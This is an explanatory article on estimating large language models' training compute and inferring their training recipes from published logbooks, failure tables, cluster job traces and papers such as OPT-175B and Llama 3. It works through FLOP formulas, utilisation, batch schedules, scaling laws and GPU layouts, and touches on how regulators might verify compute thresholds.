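# What training logbooks and cluster traces reveal about compute budgets and training recipes

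## The records a training run leaves, and who reads them

Training logbooks and cluster traces are records that AI developers and data-centre operators keep while they train large models. Engineers write some of them by hand, noting what broke overnight and which setting they changed in response. Software produces the rest by listing jobs, counting hardware faults and taking readings from thousands of chips every few seconds. Most developers keep these records private, but a few have published parts of them, mainly to help other engineers. Outsiders can use those parts to estimate how much computation a model took and infer how its makers trained it.

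Governments that want to regulate the largest training runs care about the amount of computation, but the record that shows it often also contains the training method, which a competitor would much rather have.

### How a large run proceeds

A large language model is a neural network, in essence a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers count their training text in tokens. In pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is low when the model gave the true next token a high probability, and training lowers it.

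In each training step, the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic) process one batch of text, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the loss, and update the weights. The batch size is the number of tokens in that batch, often millions. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Engineers usually raise it over the first few thousand steps and then lower it slowly. The optimiser, the rule that turns the calculations into an update, keeps running averages for every weight from one step to the next, so these must be saved along with the weights.

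No single GPU can hold a model of this size or process the text in a reasonable time, so engineers split the work across many GPUs. Some hold different layers of the model, while others hold copies of the same layers and process different parts of the batch. The copies must combine their results at every step before the run can continue, so one slow machine delays all the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that a single GPU failure may force the entire job to restart.

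A run that fails can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Meta did this by hand after hardware faults, pausing the run, testing the machines, setting the suspect ones aside and resuming from the last checkpoint. If a run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and a GPU fails at step 1,060, the run resumes from step 1,000 and repeats 60 steps. Engineers also stop and restart healthy runs to install faster code or try a new setting, which *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a manual restart.

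Repeating the 60 steps used GPU time without advancing the training. The effective training time ratio (ETTR), a term used by ByteDance's engineers, is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes lasting progress.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers, and a run's training compute is the total number of FLOPs it performs. Chips never sustain their advertised peak speed. Utilisation, short for model FLOPs utilisation or MFU, is the share of that peak that goes into the model's own calculations while the job is running. If a chip could perform 1,000 trillion FLOP per second and delivers 400 trillion to the model, its utilisation is 40%. Effective training time falls when the job stops or repeats work, so a run can do well on one measure and badly on the other. An estimate of compute from GPU counts and dates needs both.

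The recipe is everything that defines how a model is trained: its design, the data mixture, the order of stages, the batch sizes, the learning rates, and any fixes engineers made along the way. The term comes from the industry. Meta's Llama 3 paper has a section called "Training Recipe", and ByteDance's engineers use the term for the sequence of stages from a small warm-up run to final tuning.

### Five published sources

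On 3 May 2022, Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was releasing the full logbook of a 175-billion-parameter model it had trained on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the run, the logbook fills 114 pages and records the on-call engineers' work from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* on 23 July 2024. It describes a family of models, and Meta trained the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It is a research paper rather than a raw log, but it includes tables of failures and utilisation and a long account of the training settings.

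Shanghai AI Laboratory released *AcmeTrace*, a job trace with hardware readings from March to August 2023 on two clusters, Seren and Kalos, which have 4,704 A100 GPUs in total. The laboratory and its partners analysed the clusters in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024).

ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, built ByteRobust to detect faults in training jobs and recover from them. Wan and colleagues presented the system at a computer systems conference in October 2025. They included a table of incidents from three months of jobs, along with curves of loss and utilisation.

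Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, published *From Detection to Recovery* in 2026. The report covers a cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, used to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. It combines 55 days of metrics with 73 days of operating logs and includes a table of failures.

### What each record contains

A logbook is a set of dated, free-form notes that engineers keep during a training run. A useful entry records the symptom, the change the engineers made, the checkpoint from which the run resumed, and the reason for the change. The reason matters most because other records seldom include it. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, an online guide, the OPT team recorded the intent behind each experiment as well as its numerical results, to give later decisions some context.

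Few logbooks are public. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list by the engineers Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman, has entries for OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B and IDEFICS, and for an appendix to a paper on Bloomberg's financial model. Bekman and Foreman recommend logbooks as one of the best places to learn how to handle unstable training and choose good settings, which amounts to learning another team's recipe.

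A failure table counts interruptions by type. Meta's has four columns: the component at fault, a broader category such as GPU or network, the number of interruptions, and the percentage of the total. ByteDance's engineers sort theirs by symptom, separating explicit failures, which produce an error message or exit code, from implicit ones, such as a job that hangs without any message. They put manual restarts in a separate category. Lablup's table adds the XID, a numerical fault code that Nvidia's driver writes to the system log.

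These differences make the tables hard to compare. A table organized by component might list a hung job as a network fault, while one organized by symptom might list the same job as a hang. Wan and colleagues found that some hangs came from a mistake in the engineers' own code rather than from the hardware. None of the three tables gives the time of each failure, so readers can learn the failure rate and the mix of causes but not the order of events.

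A job trace is a table exported from a cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines. It has one row per job. In the Acme trace each row gives the following:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | job number, user (as a scrambled code), type of work |
| Size | number of servers, GPUs and ordinary processors |
| Times | submission, start and end, with the length of the wait and of the job |
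| Result | completed, cancelled, failed, timed out, or stopped by a server crash |
| Total | GPU time, which is the job's duration multiplied by its number of GPUs |

In one sample row from Seren, a job on eight GPUs waited 13 seconds in the queue on 1 March 2023, ran for 2,693 seconds and finished successfully. Its GPU time is therefore 21,544 GPU-seconds, or about six GPU-hours. The row's only information about what the job computed is the type of work, listed as "Other".

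Even these simple fields need checking. Shanghai AI Lab defines duration as end time minus start time, but in both sample rows it prints for Kalos, duration is measured from submission. In one, a 64-GPU job waited 12 seconds and ran for 70, but the row lists a duration of 82 seconds and a GPU time of 5,248 GPU-seconds instead of the 4,480 that the definition would give. Two rows are a small sample, but they are reason enough to recalculate GPU time for Kalos from the timestamps before adding it up.

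Metrics are measurements that software takes repeatedly during a run. The training program reports the loss, the learning rate and the throughput, meaning the number of tokens or FLOP it processes per second. Monitoring software on the machines reports how busy the GPUs are, how much memory and power they use, and how much data crosses the network. Shanghai AI Laboratory sampled its machines every 15 seconds, and its published file of processor activity has a row for each sample and a column for each server. Lablup's analysis of GPU failures draws on 751 metrics.

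Monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation", which is roughly the share of time in which a chip is doing any work. A chip can be busy all day and still deliver a small part of its peak arithmetic, and *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* warns that the figure can be a weak indicator. A compute estimate that treats GPU utilisation as MFU will be far too high.

### What inspectors need and developers protect

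Several AI rules and proposals single out models by their training compute, on the view that larger runs tend to produce more dangerous systems. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. A threshold is only useful if somebody other than the developer can check the total. Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey how inspectors might do that in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They focus mainly on treaties between states but expect many of the same methods to work for domestic regulation.

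Their central idea for this purpose is compute accounting. A data-centre operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify as many of the entries as they can, and the operator then argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. For example, a site with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours to account for over 30 days. If inspectors can confirm harmless uses for 7 million of them, the remaining question is whether a prohibited run could fit in the other 200,000. The registry needs roughly the same fields as a job trace, plus some proof that the entries are true.

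The most thorough check in the report is partial re-running. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats short segments to see whether the results match. With that much information, an inspector could verify practically any property of the run, including its compute. The transcript therefore reveals the complete recipe and the weights. Scher and Thiergart call a registry of this information "highly private" and propose keeping it encrypted except inside the trusted facility. They concede that building a facility that both sides trust not to leak may take new hardware or very strict security.

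Inspectors could instead ask only for power draw and network traffic, which reveal little about the method and can be measured without reading any code. But a determined developer can fake these signals, for instance by accepting 20% slower training to make the run resemble ordinary use of a finished model. Even an honest developer's compute is hard to verify, because chips often repeat some calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10^25 FLOP may therefore have involved 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips. An inspector who counts operations at the chip would find 50% more than declared, and could not tell from the totals alone whether the surplus was repeated calculation or a second, undeclared run. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) excludes the repeated work, but to calculate it the inspector needs the number of tokens the run processed, which comes from the training program rather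 than a power meter.

The conflict between proving compute and protecting the recipe exists even within a single line of a training log. A typical line might give the step number, the time the step took, the throughput, the loss and the learning rate. The time and throughput help to establish compute, while the loss and learning rate belong to the recipe. The step number helps to count tokens, but it also shows when the method changed. A developer could delete some columns or report only daily totals, but how much proof of compute survives depends on what an outsider can work out from the remaining data.

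The published records can help to answer that, because their developers also disclosed many of the true figures, which outsiders can compare with their own estimates. The test is an easy one, though, because Meta, ByteDance and the others had little reason to falsify a failure table or logbook that they chose to release. Scher and Thiergart have in mind governments prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Against such an opponent, an inference that works on an accurate log would still need independent evidence that the log is genuine.

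## Calculating a run's compute from GPUs, time and utilisation

An outsider can estimate a run's training compute, C, either from the GPUs used and how long they ran or from the size of the model and how much text it processed. The two methods take most of their inputs from different records, so if the estimates differ widely, at least one of them contains a mistake or leaves something out.

### Counting from the machines

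The hardware formula multiplies five quantities:

C = GPUs × seconds × peak speed × utilisation × effective training time

The number of GPUs multiplied by the run's duration gives GPU time, which a job trace lists directly. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the FLOP a chip can perform each second. Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second (312 TFLOP/s), according to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a paper on saving GPU memory. Utilisation and effective training time then reduce the total to the work that advanced the training. Developers often report an achieved speed per GPU, which is peak speed already multiplied by utilisation.

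Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the research group fills gaps in its database of AI models, uses the example of iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT. The model's developers disclosed that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and a number format that gives the V100 a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

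Including the last term limits C to the computing that went into the finished model. A GPU that repeats 60 lost steps is still performing FLOP, so an inspector who wants to count all the arithmetic the chips did should subtract only the time when the job was stopped.

### Counting from the model

The second formula needs no information about hardware:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the model multiplies each weight once by a number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes 4 FLOP because it calculates two sets of gradients. One measures how the loss depends on each layer's weights. The other measures how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to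 continue the calculation into the previous layer. Training therefore takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The formula is approximate mainly because it leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. Those comparisons involve no weights, and the compute they take per token grows with the length of the passage. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) corrects for them, which adds about 3% for a model shaped like OPT-175B. A mixture-of-experts model needs a different adjustment because it sends each token through only some of its parameters. Epoch AI counts only those parameters. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, multiplying by all of them overestimates the compute about tenfold.

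Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence if the utilisation figure comes from the developer. Meta reported that an earlier model, LLaMA 65B, trained at about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the model's size to convert that rate into a utilisation of 49.46%. Putting 49.46% into the hardware formula therefore brings in the parameter count, which cancels out when the two formulas are compared. The comparison then tests only whether the GPU count, training time and token rate match the declared number of tokens. They do here, since 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 GPUs for 21 days comes to 1.41 trillion tokens, and Meta declared 1.4 trillion. The test is worth more to an inspector if the GPU count and dates come from a scheduler or power meter that the training team cannot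 edit.

### OPT-175B: 34 days of computing in 63

Meta put the total training compute for OPT-175B at 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP. Zhang and colleagues report using 992 A100s, each reaching up to 147 TFLOP/s. At that rate, the GPUs together perform 1.46 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so the run needed 2.95 million seconds, or 34 days. The logbook covers 63 calendar days, so on these figures the run made lasting progress only 54% of the time.

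The GPU count and the run's length are both a little uncertain. Some accounts give 1,024 GPUs rather than 992, and Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has put the length at 56 days rather than 63. With 1,024 GPUs, the share of time spent computing would be 52% over 63 days or 59% over 56. With 992 GPUs over 56 days, it would be 61%. The speed matters more. "Up to 147" TFLOP/s is the run's best speed, and a lower average would mean more days of computing and fewer lost days. At an average of 130 TFLOP/s, for instance, the GPUs would have needed 39 days, or 61% of the 63.

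Narayanan and colleagues made almost the same calculation in April 2021, seven months before the run began. They predicted that training a model of this size on 300 billion tokens would take 34 days with 1,024 A100s running at 140 TFLOP/s each. Their estimate of the computing time was right, but their formula leaves out lost time.

At six FLOP per parameter per token, training 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the length of the learning-rate schedule, takes 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's reported total is 37% higher, and this difference also needs explaining.

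The likely reason is activation recomputation, which makes an honest developer's compute hard to verify. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard most of them and run the forward pass a second time. This adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, raising the factor from 6 to 8. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the total is 4.20 × 10^23 FLOP, within 3% of Meta's figure.

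The full formula from Narayanan and colleagues closes the remaining gap. For a model with l layers of width h, trained on passages of s tokens with a vocabulary of V, and with every layer recomputed, each token costs

96 × l × h² × (1 + s/6h + V/16lh) FLOP

OPT-175B has 96 layers of width 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, and was trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. The part of the formula before the bracket comes to 1.39 × 10^12 FLOPs per token, and the bracket adds 3%. Multiplying by 300 billion training tokens gives a total of 4.30 × 10^23 FLOPs, which matches Meta's number to three significant figures.

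Training on 410 billion tokens without recomputation could also explain the total, as could repeating more than a third of the run after failures, but either would be very unlikely to produce exactly this number. The match is therefore good evidence of how Meta calculated its total. It is weaker evidence of what the chips did, because an engineer might have borrowed the formula without checking that it fitted the run. The training code, which Meta released, would be better evidence of how the run worked.

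If the GPUs did repeat every forward pass, the reported speed of 147 TFLOP/s almost certainly includes the repeats. Otherwise each GPU would have been performing about 196 TFLOP/s, or 63% of its peak. The best result in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, which focused on efficiency, was 57% with repeated work included. Excluding the repeats would leave about 110 TFLOP/s and lower OPT-175B's utilisation from 47% to 35%.

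Mixing the two kinds of count leads to false conclusions about the run. For example, dividing the 6-based total by the reported speed gives 25 days of computing, which would suggest that the cluster had wasted 60% of the calendar time.

It isn't safe to assume 8 for other models either. Engineers can recompute selectively, repeating only the steps that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and for a model of GPT-3's size this adds just 2.7% to the FLOP. Meta found enough memory to train Llama 3 on passages of 8,192 tokens with no recomputation. An outsider who doesn't know the memory settings has to allow for anything between 6 and 8.

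### Llama 3 405B and the 54 days

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the compute for its largest model as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens). *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, lists this calculation next to Meta's figure, but the match adds little support for the figure because Meta probably used the same formula.

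The hardware is a better test. For the main phase of training, Meta reports 16,384 H100s at 400 TFLOP/s each, and it puts effective training time above 90%. The length most often given for the run is 54 days, or 4.67 million seconds:

16,384 × 400 × 10^12 × 4.67 × 10^6 × 0.9 ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 28% short of the stated total, and higher GPU throughput cannot explain the gap. To reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs in that time, each GPU would have had to average 552 TFLOP/s while training. The highest speed Meta reports is 430 TFLOP/s, in a configuration with half as many GPUs.

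The mistake is treating 54 days as the length of the whole run. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports interruptions over a "54-day snapshot period of pre-training" and does not give the run's full length. At 90% effective training time, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 75 days.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 supports the longer estimate. It lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, whereas 54 days on 16,384 GPUs would supply only 21.2 million. The listed total would take 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, or longer if Meta used the smaller configuration for part of the run.

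At 400 TFLOP/s and 90% effective time, the GPU-hours give an estimate of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to Meta's total, about 5% higher. The excess could easily arise because the card does not separate the GPU-hours for pre-training from those for later tuning, and because the final stage, which used very long passages, ran at 380 TFLOP/s.

The 54-day figure has still spread. Wan and colleagues, in a 2025 systems conference paper, say that the pre-training of Llama 3 "spans 54 days". Slides posted at sam.onl (2026) list 54 days with the GPU count and the number of failures, without mentioning a snapshot. The technology site Notebookcheck combined the 54 days with 39.3 million GPU-hours, which is Meta's total for three models of different sizes. Using that many GPU-hours in 54 days would take about 30,000 GPUs, nearly twice as many as Meta used.

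Mistaking the 54 days for the length of the whole run doesn't affect the failure rate, which is still 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but it seriously distorts estimates of efficiency. Combining 54 days with the correct compute and 90% effective training time implies a utilisation of 56%, when Meta reported 41%. A rival might then spend months looking for software improvements that Meta never had.

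### Which inputs add the most error

The inputs differ enormously in how far they can throw off an estimate. In this table the largest errors come first:

| Input | Example of the mistake | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Run length and GPU count | Guessing both from second-hand reports | Up to about 31 times too high or too low |
| Chip type | Assuming H100s for a run on A100s | 3.2 times too high |
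| Utilisation | Assuming 35% when the truth is 15% | 2.3 times too high |
| Number format | Using the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run | 2 times too high |
| Effective training time | Assuming 97% for a run like OPT-175B | 1.8 times too high |
| Recomputation | Using a factor of 8 instead of 6 | 1.3 times too high |
| Attention | Leaving it out for passages of 8,192 tokens | About 8% too low |

The first row is Epoch AI's range for estimates based almost entirely on guesses about time and hardware. Its example is GPT-4, for which it had only second-hand reporting. Most of that uncertainty disappears once a developer discloses the run's dates and the number of GPUs.

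A GPU's peak speed depends on the chip type and the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them at once. Nvidia lists the H100's peak as 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8, so an outsider who uses the hardware formula without knowing the format may be off by a factor of two. The model formula is unaffected because switching to FP8 does not change how many operations a given model needs.

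A developer's own figures sometimes show which number format it used. Meta's 400 TFLOP/s is 40% of the BF16 peak and 20% of the FP8 peak, so the 41% utilisation it reports only makes sense for BF16, which is also the format listed in its table of speeds. The uncertainty can be greater with older chips. MedBERT's developers disclosed that they trained the medical model on one V100 for a week, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's dedicated matrix hardware. Epoch AI thinks these details could change the compute estimate fourfold.

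Utilisation is harder to look up because it depends on the developer's software as well as the chip. ByteDance published its curve only as a ratio to the job's lowest value, so outsiders have to assume the actual percentage. Effective training time used to be nearly as uncertain. That uncertainty matters less for recent large runs if other developers match the 90% that Meta reports, or the up to 97% that ByteDance reports for a three-month job. But both companies were describing systems they had reason to be proud of, and a less experienced team might do much worse.

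Errors in counting operations are small by comparison. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints, adds up Llama 3's operations layer by layer and gets 3.49 × 10^25 FLOP, 8% below Meta's total. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per passage of 8,192 tokens, which comes to 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP over 15.6 trillion tokens, 9% above Meta's total. Attention accounts for nearly all of that 9%. It would matter more in Llama 3's final stage, where passages grew to about 131,000 tokens and comparing tokens with each other could take more compute than the operations on the weights. But that stage covered only about 800 billion tokens, so even if every passage had been at full length, attention there would have added no more than 7% to the run's compute.

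### Estimating runs that developers keep secret

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer discloses the size of the model and its training data, because the hardware method usually needs an assumed utilisation. When only the hardware is known, it treats 30–50% utilisation as typical for large distributed runs. In a comparison of research spending with the cost of final training runs, however, it assumes 15–35% for pre-training. Using the midpoint of one range instead of the other changes a hardware-based estimate by a factor of 1.6, which is more than full recomputation would change it.

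The same comparison assumes utilisation of just 5–20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, because producing the answers uses the chips inefficiently. Producing them also takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so an outsider cannot just add these tokens to the pre-training total and multiply by 6. Epoch AI handles the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with utilisation values drawn from the assumed range and reports the spread of results.

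When neither a model's hardware nor its design is public, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. For leading language models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. The method overestimates compute if the developer's recipe is more efficient than those of the comparison models, because a better recipe gets higher scores from the same compute.

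Epoch AI labels its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. For the best-documented runs, these intervals are much wider than the evidence requires. *Compute-intensive models* rates Llama 3 405B "Confident", for example, although the estimates above, from GPU-hours and from counting operations, all fall within 10% of Meta's figure.

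These margins matter if a regulator has to apply a threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP set by the EU's AI Act. Any of the Llama 3 estimates, including the mistaken one based on 54 days, would put that model well over the threshold. But even a "Confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for an undisclosed model would range from about 0.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, so a regulator could not tell whether the model was over the threshold.

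Epoch AI has also begun to estimate how many chips whole companies have. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes its method for OpenAI, which is to divide the electrical capacity the company added in a year among chip types according to Nvidia's sales. In a hypothetical example, a company adds 100 megawatts in a year when H100s make up 60% of the power capacity Nvidia sold and A100s the rest. At 1,500 watts per H100 and 1,000 per A100, the company would have added 40,000 of each.

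A company's total chips limit the compute available for any one run, but the limit is usually well above what the run used. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT-175B cost about twice as much once they included downtime, smaller comparison models and trial runs to test individual choices. Meta AI said at the time that research and development can take ten times the resources of training the final model. To estimate a single run's compute from a company's total, an outsider would still need to know how the company divided its chips among jobs.

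## What step counts, batch sizes and GPU layouts say about the recipe

The number of steps in a training schedule times the batch size gives the amount of training text, which is needed for the model formula for compute. Many developers keep that amount secret because it shows how much usable data they have.

### From steps to tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions the planned length of the 405B run only in passing, as the 1,200,000 steps over which the learning rate falls. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens to keep early training stable, then doubled the batch size twice for efficiency. The paper puts the two switches at 252 million and 2.87 trillion tokens. The 252 million is probably a misprint, but it hardly affects the total:

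| Tokens per batch | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 63 | 0.25 billion |
| 8 million | about 358,700 | 2.87 trillion |
| 16 million | about 841,200 | 13.46 trillion |
| All | 1,200,000 | 16.3 trillion |

These batch sizes are rounded. The largest batch held 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens, or 16,777,216 tokens, and if the smaller ones were exactly a half and a quarter of that, the total rises to 17.3 trillion. An outsider who knew only the step count and one batch size would get a much less accurate total, either 4.8 trillion tokens using the starting batch size or 19.2 trillion using the final one.

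Meta reports training on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the schedule overestimates the data by 5–11%. Meta may have stopped early, after about 1.1 million steps. But according to the paper's overview, Meta trained on the 15.6 trillion tokens in passages of 8,192 tokens, then continued training on longer passages. If the 800 billion tokens of long-context training were additional, the run processed 16.4 trillion tokens, much closer to the plan. A log of completed steps would show which explanation is right.

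*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a run that kept the batch at 100.6 million tokens throughout. Its 45 trillion tokens therefore took about 447,000 steps, and multiplying any step number in the log by the batch size gives the number of tokens processed by that point. For an earlier pair of models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives only the final batch sizes, 75.5 million and 94.4 million tokens, and mentions that training began with smaller ones. Multiplying the final size by the number of steps would overestimate the token count, by an amount that depends on how long the increase took.

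Deleting the batch size from a log may not hide it. If the log still gives the time per step and the throughput in tokens per second, multiplying them gives the batch size. The step time alone is informative to someone who knows the model and the hardware. For a 405-billion-parameter model, a batch of 16.8 million tokens takes 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP, which Meta's 16,384 GPUs would complete in 6.2 seconds at 400 TFLOP/s each. If the step time suddenly doubles on the same number of GPUs, the most likely explanation is that the batch size doubled too.

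### From a compute budget to a model size

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts which combination gives the lowest loss.

Meta chose a series of budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Plotting loss against size gave a U-shaped curve for every budget, and the bottom of the curve marked the best model for that amount of compute. Meta then fitted a power law to the number of tokens those best models had used:

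optimal tokens = A × C^α

Extending this line to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 4,000 times the largest test budget, predicted a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built one with 405 billion parameters. An outsider who knew only the compute and Meta's ratio of about 41 tokens per parameter could have used the formula compute = 6 × parameters × tokens to estimate the size at 392 billion, 3% too low.

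The ratio of tokens to parameters is the least reliable part of the estimate, because it depends on the developer's data and methods. The best-known scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, suggests roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Applying that ratio to Llama 3's compute budget would give 563 billion parameters. Meta also found that the loss curves flatten near their minimum as compute budgets grow, so a developer can move some way from the optimum with little loss in performance.

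An outsider using Meta's printed formula would also get the wrong answer. With the stated values, A = 0.29 and α = 0.53, a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gives 10.5 trillion tokens rather than Meta's 16.55 trillion, and so a model of about 605 billion parameters. Small changes in the exponent have a large effect at this scale, but ordinary rounding of both values could raise the token count to at most 14.3 trillion. An exponent of about 0.538, truncated to 0.53 instead of rounded to 0.54, would explain the difference.

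A step log and a separate compute estimate can together give a model's approximate parameter count without a scaling law. Dividing the 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP estimated from Meta's GPU-hours by 6 × 17.3 trillion tokens gives 385 billion parameters, 5% below the true figure. This works whether or not the developer was trying to choose the best size.

### Small models and mixtures of experts

Many developers deliberately train small models far past the compute-optimal point given by a scaling law. Meta trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens each. Meta's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3*, explains that a larger model could reach the same performance with less training compute, but a smaller one is much more efficient to run afterwards. *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review* puts the 8B model's training data at 75 times the Chinchilla-optimal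 amount.

Training the 8B model took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. An outsider who assumed 41 tokens per parameter would infer from this that the model had 54 billion parameters, nearly seven times the real size. The same method would give about 160 billion for the 70B model. That error is smaller because training a 70B model on 15 trillion tokens is closer to the assumed ratio.

Mixture-of-experts models cause a different problem, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. A small component called a router picks which few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts, process the token. As *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) explains, adding experts increases the total number of parameters, but each token still passes through only a few experts.

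For an ordinary, or dense, model, a scaling law needs only the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

The other letters are constants that the developer fits. Once the compute is known, choosing N also fixes D, so there is a single best size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses a longer formula for mixtures of experts, with terms for sparsity, roughly the share of the model that each token skips. At every budget tested, greater sparsity raised the best number of total parameters and lowered the best number of active ones. Compute alone therefore doesn't determine the size, even if the developer follows the law exactly. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) lists several other laws that separate total from active parameters, some of which also depend on the number of experts or how finely the developer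 divides them.

A rule for dense models can fail badly when applied to a sparse one such as DeepSeek's larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. It trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For that much compute, Meta's ratio would suggest a dense model of some 200 billion parameters, four times the active number and an eighth of the total.

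Dividing compute by 6 × tokens still works, but it gives the number of active parameters. Finding the total size takes another clue, such as the size of a checkpoint. The active count can also vary within a model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing an answer. Training requires a prediction after almost every token, so 16 billion is presumably the right figure for estimating compute, and using 8 billion would halve the estimate.

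### Reading a GPU layout

Engineers can divide a training job among GPUs in four ways, and Meta used all of them for Llama 3:

- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer. The GPUs sharing a layer exchange results several times per layer, so they need very fast connections.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs different layers. Text passes through the groups in turn, much as a car passes along an assembly line.
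- Context parallelism cuts a long passage into pieces and gives each piece to different GPUs.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different passages.

Multiplying the four numbers gives the GPU count. Meta lists these layouts for the 405B model:

| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Tokens per passage | TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 430 |
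| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 400 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 380 |

The middle row describes 8 × 1 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs, which hold 128 copies of the model on 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs each. If the number of copies goes from 64 to 128 and nothing else changes, Meta has added hardware.

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) explains why Meta chose eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline ranks. Each server has eight GPUs with fast links between them, so eight-way tensor parallelism keeps the heaviest traffic inside the server. Meta needed 16 pipeline ranks, which are groups of GPUs that each hold some of the model's layers, to fit the model into memory.

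The Llama 3 model had 128 layers at first, eight for each of the 16 ranks. But the first rank also had to hold the embedding, which turns tokens into numbers, and the last had to calculate the output. Both are large because the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Meta removed one layer from each of those two ranks to balance the load, leaving 126. Based on the model's published dimensions, each layer has about 3.2 billion parameters, so the change cut the model from roughly 412 billion to 406 billion. The exact model size therefore depends partly on the GPU layout, not just on a scaling law. In tests on a smaller version, the better balance raised speed by 6.5%, and it also freed enough memory to avoid repeating calculations.

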